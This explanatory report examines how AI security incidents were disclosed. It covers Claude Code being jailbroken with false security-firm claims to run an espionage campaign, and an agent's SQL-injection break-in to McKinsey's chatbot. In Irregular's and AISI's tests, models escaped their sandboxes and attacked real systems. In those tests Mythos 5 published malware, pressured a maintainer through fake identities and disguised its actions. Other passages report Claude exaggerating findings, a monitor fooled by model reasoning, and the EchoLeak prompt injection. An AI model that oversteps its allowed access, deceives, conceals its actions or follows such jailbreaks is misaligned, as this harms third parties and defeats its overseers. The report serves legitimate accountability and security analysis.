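Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into organisations' systems. They told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude then used ordinary open-source hacking tools to scan networks, find weaknesses, test stolen passwords and sort through stolen data. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

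Anthropic could see what the hackers typed and what Claude did, so it is well placed to report that the misuse happened. It also included unflattering details about its product. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data or claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

Other conclusions required more inference. The best-known is that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work. Anthropic bases this on the pace and volume of requests, but doesn't explain what it counted. In one example from the report, Claude works for one to four hours, then a human spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. AI did 86 to 99 per cent of that work if it is measured by time, but none of it if it is measured by decisions to go ahead.

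Neither measure includes the software that coordinated the attack, which people had to build. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building it the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. Yet Anthropic's shorter web summary omits the word "tactical" and attributes 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign" to AI.

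Anthropic also first wrote in the summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. CyberScoop wrongly reported at the start of its article that at least 30 organisations had been breached, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a few breaches.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving its reasons in the report. Klein later said that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, that their targets suited China's Ministry of State Security, and that they mostly worked from nine to six, with weekends off and a break during a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not share. Working hours are easy to fake, so the attribution depends heavily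 on evidence that outsiders can't see.

#### The missing indicators

Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise" with its report, though security firms normally do. These are traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses and the hashes of their files, that other organisations can search for in their own records. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that defenders could do nothing with the report and that the attack techniques it described were all familiar. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked how often humans had intervened and how reliable Claude's work had been.

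Other companies had shared more. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points to a report from the previous month in which the security firm Volexity gave indicators for a group that it believed was using language models. The same article quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta competes with Anthropic, and the accusation has no bearing on whether the break-ins took place. But Anthropic sells Claude, and its report recommends AI, including Claude, for defence against such attacks.

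Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may have helped many of the most likely victims, but it didn't help readers judge the report.

Public indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They could have helped other investigators confirm a break-in and perhaps connect it with a known group, but not determine how much of the work Claude did. That evidence is in Anthropic's logs, and an outsider would have to read a sample of them to check the 80 to 90 per cent figure.

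*Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE's widely used ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, lists many that the group used. It adds no independent evidence, because it cites the same single source for technique after technique. MITRE does describe the culprit more cautiously than Anthropic, as "likely China nexus".

#### What Anthropic published later

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over one year. The analysis gives some of the context that the espionage case had lacked, and shows that the case, which made headlines in November, was extreme. On Anthropic's own risk scale of 0 to 100, the average account scored 46.8 and the espionage group scored 100. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 per cent) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network,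 as the espionage group had done.

Guru and colleagues explain how they chose the accounts, which case studies rarely do. They included those with enough recorded detail to classify, but they don't give the total number of bans. Minor offenders probably leave less detail, so 6.5 per cent may be too high for banned accounts in general. They also found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to about 56 per cent in the second, and concede that better detection may explain some of the rise.

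Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) does more to address critics' concerns. It lists indicators for several new cases, including web domains and app names from a network of fake dating apps, and specifies which indicators went only to Apple and Google. For a Russian espionage case, it also cites a July report from Microsoft on the same method of delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, so readers can compare the two accounts. Near the top, Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

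### CodeWall and McKinsey's chatbot

Lilli is an AI assistant that more than 43,000 employees of the consultancy McKinsey use to search documents and discuss their work. In March 2026 the start-up CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli's database within two hours. The announcement, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, ends by inviting other companies to try the agent, which is CodeWall's product.

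The agent found 22 entry points in Lilli's software that required no login, according to The Stack. One was open to SQL injection, a decades-old trick in which an attacker slips database commands into a place meant for ordinary data. Lilli's developers had protected the values that users submitted but not the names of the fields. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent made 15 blind attempts, and each error message revealed a little more until real data came back. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The agent could also change data, including the instructions that governed how Lilli answered.

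Two days later, McKinsey published its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), which confirmed the vulnerability and reported that it had been fixed within hours. The company said its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data or confidential client information.

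The flaw almost certainly exists, because the company with the most reason to deny it has confirmed it. The dispute is about how much the agent could reach and how much it took.

McKinsey said that the files themselves were stored separately and were never at risk, according to ig.technology. That fits the summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), which refers to 728,000 file *names*. A file name can be sensitive if, for example, it reveals that a client is planning a takeover, but exposing a list of names is much less serious than exposing the documents. CodeWall's figures could also count database rows rather than records that the agent retrieved. An agent can learn that a table has 46.5 million rows without reading any of the messages in it.

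McKinsey's statement also leaves gaps. It covers client information but doesn't mention employees' messages, in which consultants presumably discuss clients. Its finding of "no evidence" also depends on the records the investigators had. If Lilli's software kept poor logs, there might be little evidence to find. The OECD summary states that no client data had been compromised, which McKinsey had not said. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* is more careful. It qualifies CodeWall's claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly" and includes McKinsey's reply.

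Outsiders could not repeat the attack because McKinsey had fixed the vulnerability. In its statement, McKinsey neither confirmed nor disputed the counts of messages and accounts, so CodeWall is the only source for those figures.

CodeWall also wrote that its product, the agent, found the flaw because it "doesn't follow checklists", and that McKinsey's own scanners had missed the problem in more than two years. One success can't establish how good the agent is. Readers would need to know how many other companies it had attacked without success, and whether a human tester with the same two hours would have found the same flaw. The case also provides little evidence about the security of language models, because the weakness was in the ordinary software around the AI, as it was in Microsoft's video application.

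### What firms could still release

Firms have good reasons to withhold some details. A client's contract may forbid publication. Naming a victim can attract further attacks, especially before the victim has repaired the damage. Working prompts and code can help imitators, so the NYU team withheld its scripts and the requests it sent to the model. Publishing an attacker's internet address may lead the attacker to abandon it while investigators are still watching it.

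Firms tend to withhold more than these reasons justify. Anthropic could have kept its prompts secret and still said what "80 to 90 per cent" was a percentage of, given the exact number of break-ins, and reported how often Claude's claimed findings were false. None of that would help an imitator much. Addresses and file hashes are more sensitive, but the company could publish them once the accounts were closed and the victims warned.

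CodeWall could publish a log showing how many records its agent retrieved, with the contents blacked out. McKinsey could name the forensics firm and say how far back the logs went and whether anyone had read employees' messages. If either company considered even that too sensitive, an outside expert they both accepted could examine the evidence and publish a one-page finding.

Totals are the easiest results to publish without exposing a client. A firm with only three banks among its clients can't safely write that one bank's chatbot leaked balances, since people in the industry might guess which bank it was. But it can write that 10 of its 200 engagements that year found a serious flaw and that clients had fixed seven of those flaws by December. Microsoft could do the same for its 80 operations without naming a product. A firm might still withhold its totals because a low number could make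 its testers look weak and a high one could alarm its customers, but those are commercial reasons, and withholding the totals wouldn't make clients or victims any safer.

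## How the failures in Irregular's AI tests came to light in 2026

A testing firm that can choose which successes to publish has even more reason not to disclose its own mistakes. Between January and early July 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during tests run with the evaluation firm Irregular. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed until late July, and the public did not hear about Google's case until September.

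The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some of the evaluation environments had live internet access, although the developers believed they were sealed. In one scenario, Irregular had also given its fictional target the name of a real company's website.

### Anthropic's search

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That led Anthropic to check its own records, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at a test) in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in six runs, all in Irregular's environments:

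- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name. It did so in four runs, taking passwords and other credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
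- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic began the search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It had identified the three incidents by Friday. It told Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A breach survey like IBM's would have missed both cases, because companies can report only the breaches they know about. PyPI's automated security systems, by contrast, removed the malicious package after about an hour. Those systems evidently didn't alert Anthropic or Irregular, neither of which knew about the open internet connection until the July search.

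The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

### How the other cases became public

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August. One of its models had also attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, exploiting a basic weakness and using credentials it found. OpenAI added that Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers, but did not say which ones.

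Meta's case came out through the press. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed people who said Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed a breach and attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted by Willison (2026).

Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask for a time-stamped account of when Meta detected the activity and when it told the affected organisation. She also asked whether other Meta models had ever gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Meta had published a fuller retrospective by mid-September, but Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, complained that only fifteen words of it were about the website the model had breached.

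On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected, and the company declined to answer (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A spokesperson said the known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed break-ins.

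On 18 September Google confirmed a further case, in which Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model apparently retrieved no information from them. According to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' disclosures concerned the same issue and said it had told the relevant developers in late July.

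| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer found out | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own searches, in July and August | Its own posts, 30 July and September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | From Irregular, 29 July | Its own post, 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | From Irregular, late July, by Irregular's account | Press report, confirmed 5 August |
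| Google | May | From Irregular, late July, by Irregular's account | Press report, confirmed 18 September |

If Irregular's account is right, Google knew about the break-ins for about seven weeks before confirming them, while OpenAI took six days to publish. Irregular knew about Google's case when it declined to answer the reporter's question on 7 August. It may have had no right to reveal a client's incident, but when a contract stops a tester from naming a client, the client can decide when others learn of the tester's mistake.

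#### Conflicting dates

Anthropic's incidents began in January, Google's case dates from May, and Meta's test took place in early July, although Constantin places all the break-ins in May. Anthropic also found its incidents itself and told Irregular about them, which conflicts with Constantin's claim that Irregular informed all four developers. Irregular's account supports this, since the company wrote that it had contained the problem after working on it with a customer. The "relevant developers" that Irregular told in late July were therefore probably the other three.

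The first report on Meta came out on Wednesday, 5 August. CNN reported that Meta confirmed the breach that Wednesday, and Blunt Rochester's letter cites a Reuters story from 5 August. Fortune (2026) dates the first report to Thursday, which would be 6 August. The Google story, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), is timestamped less than a minute after midnight universal time on 19 September, when it was still 18 September in the United States.

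### Anthropic's revised count and verdict

In September, Anthropic raised its count from three incidents to four. In July it had used AI agents to search the records, and the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, the evaluator Anthropic had asked to review the incidents. The transcripts showed that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, which was long enough for someone watching to have stepped in.

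Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The July figure was accurate for the runs Anthropic searched, although many readers probably took it as the total. The September search was much broader, but it still relied on the company's own model to review related models' conduct. In separate experiments, Anthropic found that one kind of AI monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. The September search did catch that incident, which is reassuring, although Anthropic already knew about it.

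The explanation for the incidents changed more than the count of them. In July, Anthropic judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is the model itself behaving in a way its developers don't want. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told it had no internet access and so had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

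Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, took a partly different view. It attributed the failures to poor operational security and two faults in the models: they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. In September, Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned outright.

It based this verdict partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual results from the incident without the surrounding context. In the original run, the model had apparently favoured the interpretation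 that let it continue.

The experiments also weakened one of the most encouraging findings from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the research model, stopped when it identified its target as real, although the company cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from single cases. When researchers reran that incident, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

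By September, Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records during its attack. The July post had mentioned the stolen credentials and the database but no deletions.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It said it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The early disclosure was still useful because it gave the affected organisations and other developers information they could act on, and its dates and basic facts have held up. But its interpretation favoured Anthropic's product, and six days was too short to test that interpretation. The later conclusion is more credible because it is based on experiments and goes against Anthropic's interests.

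### One issue or several incidents

In mid-August, between the Meta and Google disclosures, Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which argues that the disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Constantin found this persuasive, writing that four developers losing control of four models would be a story about what AI can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a story about managing a supplier.

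Counting faulty setups is useful for repairing the environment, because fixing one should prevent all the break-ins it allowed, but what matters to the victims is how many organisations were broken into. The developers' figures add up to eight: three for Anthropic's original incidents, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. This total probably counts at least one organisation more than once. Irregular said that several models attacked the website with the shared name, and if all four developers counted it among their victims, the total is at most five. Neither total includes the victims of the January incident or the other systems that ran the PyPI package.

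Someone studying the models would count differently again. The same open connection made it possible to attack real systems in many runs, but the models did so in only a few. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, then found a free email service and published malware. The open connection made that possible but doesn't explain why the model tried so hard. Anthropic's September findings therefore weaken the argument that the affair was only about a supplier, although Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

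Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for its January incident, and Meta's model got out in early July. If Irregular is right that one issue caused every case, it persisted through about six months of testing for four leading AI developers. Counting the cases as a single incident makes the affair sound smaller, but it also means that one mistake went undetected for longer and affected more clients than separate mistakes would have.

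Public databases have not adopted Irregular's way of counting. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists Meta's case as an incident of its own.

### What outsiders could check in Irregular's account

CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the post was unsigned and gave few details about the repairs. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reported that the account was being called "marketing spin". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity academic, objected that an outsider could not falsify anything in it.

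Woodward's objection is fair as a description of the post. Irregular did not give the dates of the break-ins, the number of simulations, the models involved or any extracts from its logs. But other companies' disclosures later made it possible to test some of its claims:

| What Irregular wrote in August | How it compares with other accounts |
| --- | --- |
| The issue came from a single evaluation scenario | Anthropic says each of its first three incidents had a different scenario |
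| The post followed public comments from "all relevant customers" | Google confirmed its case five weeks later |
| Models mainly believed they were in a simulation | In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognised that its target was real |
| The break-ins happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations" | Nobody outside can check this, because Irregular gives no totals |
| There was no evidence that a customer's data had leaked | This says nothing about the companies the models broke into, which were not customers |

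Irregular's claim about a single scenario is either wrong or covers only part of the affair. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the shared company name, since it wrote that it would mainly discuss that case. But its account would then leave out the malicious PyPI package and the scan of 9,000 targets, which also happened in its environments.

The remark about "all relevant customers" is harder to defend. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, so it should have known in August that Google had not yet commented. Later in the same post, it wrote more accurately that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures, but a reader who saw only the summary at the top would have concluded that no other developer was affected.

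The importance of the 1 in 10,000 rate depends on how many simulations Irregular runs. The company says it usually runs at least thousands before a model's release. If it ran 50,000 in a year, it could expect five such failures at that rate. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, can't confirm Irregular's figure, because Anthropic's total included tests other than Irregular's.

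Irregular's explanation for missing the break-ins deserves more sympathy, because hacking tests fill their logs with attacks and ordinary security software raises alarms about behaviour the test is meant to produce. The break-ins also usually began late in a simulation, after hundreds of steps. But an environment that is supposed to be sealed should never connect to an outside address, so a tester could have looked for those connections instead of trying to tell acceptable attacks from unacceptable ones. That check would be less useful in tests that deliberately allow internet access, which Irregular says is sometimes necessary because real attackers have it.

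Irregular also acted quickly, telling OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It says it disabled the affected evaluation and made sure the affected parties were notified. Because it depends on its clients, it had strong reasons to leave the public announcements to them.

#### Irregular's replies since

In Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said the company had investigated "what happened and what all the effects were". He said its focus was shifting to helping the industry prepare for more powerful models. Irregular had described its audit as "still ongoing" in the August post, and Anthropic's fourth incident and Google's three break-ins had not yet been disclosed.

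In August, Irregular also promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely. It had not announced a publication date by 3 November, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. That day, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference in London that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured. He mentioned time pressure and said the company had corrected the problem the same day.

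Lahav's remarks were clearer about the cause than the August post. Time pressure is a plausible explanation, because Irregular says its evaluations typically have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. "The same day" must mean the day somebody found the problem, since models had been getting out since January. Neither Lahav's reported remarks nor the August post explains who was responsible for checking the connection, or why nobody noticed earlier that it was open.

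Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the tests as they run. Testers must also alert a human and stop the run if a model goes out of bounds. These measures address the technical failure, but as published they don't specify how soon a tester should tell other clients or the public. OpenAI said in August that it would set up clearer procedures for notifying people about incidents.

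### A fuller report from the UK government

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure at almost the same time. Irregular was not involved in these tests, and AISI had given the models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

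In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute shut down the tests within about an hour of the alert. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day.

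| | Irregular's August post | AISI's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total number of runs | Not given | 122 |
| Runs that went wrong | "A handful" | 10 |
| Models involved | Not named | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| When it happened | Not given | 25 to 28 July |
| How the tester learned of it | Through work with a customer | Its own security alert |
| Mistakes admitted | An overlooked company name, internet access left on | Flawed instructions in some runs, no purpose-built monitoring, outdated view of the risk |

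AISI did not report how often each model's runs had problems, but readers can work this out from its published totals. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Both of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run, so the other nine problem runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 21 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3 per cent of Sol's.

These percentages are not good estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI also admitted that some instructions wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the rules. It warned against generalising from a few events under such specific conditions.

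Anthropic wrote in its September post that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions in the four incidents in Irregular's environments. That statement doesn't cover AISI's tests, in which the same model, Mythos 5, disguised what it had done.

AISI could publish more, partly because it doesn't sell testing to the developers. It still relies on them for access to models with their safeguards switched off, and it has a reputation to protect. In its report, AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests, then praises its own "strong safety practices" a few paragraphs later. But outsiders can compare its figures with OpenAI's account, which gives the same number of actions by Sol and describes each one.

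Epoch AI, a research group, was the affected party in a case connected with tests by Trajectory Labs, and wrote about it. An affected organisation can examine its own records and describe what reached its systems without waiting for the tester or the developer to publish. The main accounts of the Irregular affair do not name the organisations whose systems the models entered, so readers have mostly had to rely on the testers and developers for descriptions of the damage.

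### METR's review

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. AISI also plans a METR review of its own tests.

Anthropic discovered the January incident while gathering transcripts for the review, before METR published anything. Knowing that an outsider would read the records evidently made the company look more carefully at which ones it had.

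The initial eight weeks would presumably have ended by late November. EconoTimes' 3 November summary of the affair mentions no findings from METR. METR has published a review of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, but that is separate from any investigation of Irregular's tests.

That earlier review shows how much a review depends on its terms. METR (2026) took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 of free model use for its experiments. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, and the review excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

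Anthropic's agreement appears broader, because METR can look beyond the dates of the incidents. METR should be able to check whether Anthropic missed other break-ins and whether Anthropic's new verdict on the models is sound. But Anthropic describes access to its own transcripts and employees, and does not mention Irregular's internal records. METR would need those records to establish when anyone at Irregular first saw signs of the open connection, and exactly when Irregular told Meta and Google.

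## Disclosure rules in penetration testing and in AI testing

Irregular's silence about its clients would be normal for a penetration-testing firm. Penetration-test reports are usually private, and a bank that has its payment server tested will rarely show outsiders the full results. Critics who want AI testing to be more open still sometimes cite conventional security testing as a model.

Well-known public warnings about flaws in Windows or web browsers come from a separate process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first, then publishes after a fix is released or a deadline passes. An AI security firm may work under both sets of rules, keeping one client's results secret while publishing a flaw it found in another company's product.

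### From the contract to the customer letter

When a bank hires a firm to test its website and chatbot, the two sides first agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone, and whom to call if something breaks. The bank's written permission matters because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in most countries. Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt these practices, and add that the rules should state who will report any flaws to outside suppliers and when anyone may publish them.

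The testers then attack and write a confidential report, which ranks the flaws by severity, explains how to reproduce each one and recommends fixes. The bank decides what to fix and may pay for a retest, in which the testers repeat their successful attacks to see whether the fixes work. The full report stays with the bank, whose lawyers may restrict access to it further.

When a large customer asks for proof of testing, the bank typically sends a short letter from the testing firm. The letter lists the test dates and the systems covered, and may add that no serious findings remain open. An accurate letter can still mislead if the scope was narrow, so the customer should ask what was tested before asking what the testers found.

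AI developers are more open than the bank in one respect. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer might disclose about a test, including the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI has published such details with several models. But a description of testing doesn't show that the repairs worked, and the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were weakest on that point.

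AI testers also seem less careful about the first step, "pre-engagement", when tester and client normally agree on scope. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported this stage. Researchers may leave contracts out of their papers, so commercial practice could be better than this suggests.

#### What accreditation checks

Buyers can look for accreditation from CREST, a non-profit body for the security testing industry. CREST assesses a firm's testing methods, handling of client data and quality controls, and requires it to follow a code of conduct. It also sets exams for individual testers. These checks should screen out firms that have no method or no qualified staff.

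However, accreditation applies to the firm, not to the scope or length of a particular test. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also officially certified, but this did not prevent the false reports.

AI evaluators have begun writing their own standards. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, cites AEF-1 in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. A penetration tester's duty is mainly to the client, while Transluce also wants to preserve its freedom to publish.

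### The public channel for flaws in products

Coordinated disclosure often starts when someone the product's maker did not hire finds a flaw and reports it privately. The maker's security team triages the report, checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. The maker then develops a fix and publishes an advisory explaining what customers should do. The flaw normally gets a CVE, a shared public identifier, and the finder publishes the details.

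The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how makers should receive reports and publish advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between. Neither sets a deadline, so finders set their own. Without a deadline, a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for years, but if the deadline is too short, attackers will learn about the flaw before customers have a fix.

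AI is changing that balance, because attackers who use it may find the same flaw sooner. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*.

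| Who reports the flaw | Time before publication |
| --- | --- |
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | Normally 45 days, whether or not a fix exists |
| Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, under its 2021 policy | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maker meets the deadline, details follow 30 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days |
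| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for others |

More than 530 organisations can issue CVEs, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are software makers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first chance to assign a number to the organisation with the most appropriate scope, which is often the maker. If a flaw is already public and that organisation refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher authority in the programme must decide whether the flaw qualifies. The maker can therefore delay a public entry but shouldn't be able to block it indefinitely.

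The two systems can conflict when the bank's testers find a flaw in a commercial chatbot product. Other customers of that product need to know, but the bank's contract may forbid the testers from telling anyone. Sinha and colleagues therefore want the contract to name the party responsible for telling the maker.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, reported a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An attacker could get Copilot to leak sensitive data by sending someone an email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

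| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January | Aim reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft reserves a CVE number and attempts a fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw |
| 11 June | Aim and Microsoft publish |
| 14 June | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, records no known exploitation |

Goldman's (2025) *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss as saying that five months was on the "(very) high side". He said the vulnerability was new and that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May.

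Even if Aim sent its report on the last day of January, CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would have passed on 17 March and Project Zero's 90-day deadline on 1 May. Aim chose to wait for a full fix, and customers used a vulnerable product for months without knowing. Publishing in March would have let them switch Copilot off, but it would also have given attackers a method that still worked.

#### What outsiders could verify

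With ordinary software, a researcher can install the old version, repeat the attack, then install the new version and confirm that it fails. Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers, and once Microsoft had replaced the vulnerable version for everyone, nobody outside the company could repeat the original attack or measure how often it worked. In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the affected-version field contains only a dash.

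The evidence that the flaw existed is still very strong, because Microsoft confirmed it in its own product and rated it critical. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) says the company had begun issuing CVEs for its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. Without that policy, readers might have had only Aim's account.

The severity is less certain. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Both assumed that an attacker could steal highly sensitive data over the internet without help from the victim. Microsoft also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but NIST assumed neither.

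Aim had stronger evidence that the flaw existed than that it was new. It presented EchoLeak as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) instead describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim sold protection for AI systems, and Gruss told Fortune that he "would be terrified" if he ran a company deploying AI agents.

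#### Whether anyone used it

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not exploited EchoLeak. Microsoft also told Fortune that its customers were unaffected. Microsoft is best placed to know because it runs the service, but its statement to Fortune didn't explain how it had checked. Victims could hardly have checked for themselves because, according to Gruss, the attack made Copilot hide where its instructions had come from.

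CISA's entry of "none" under exploitation means that there is no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. The entry is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't imply that CISA searched Microsoft's logs.

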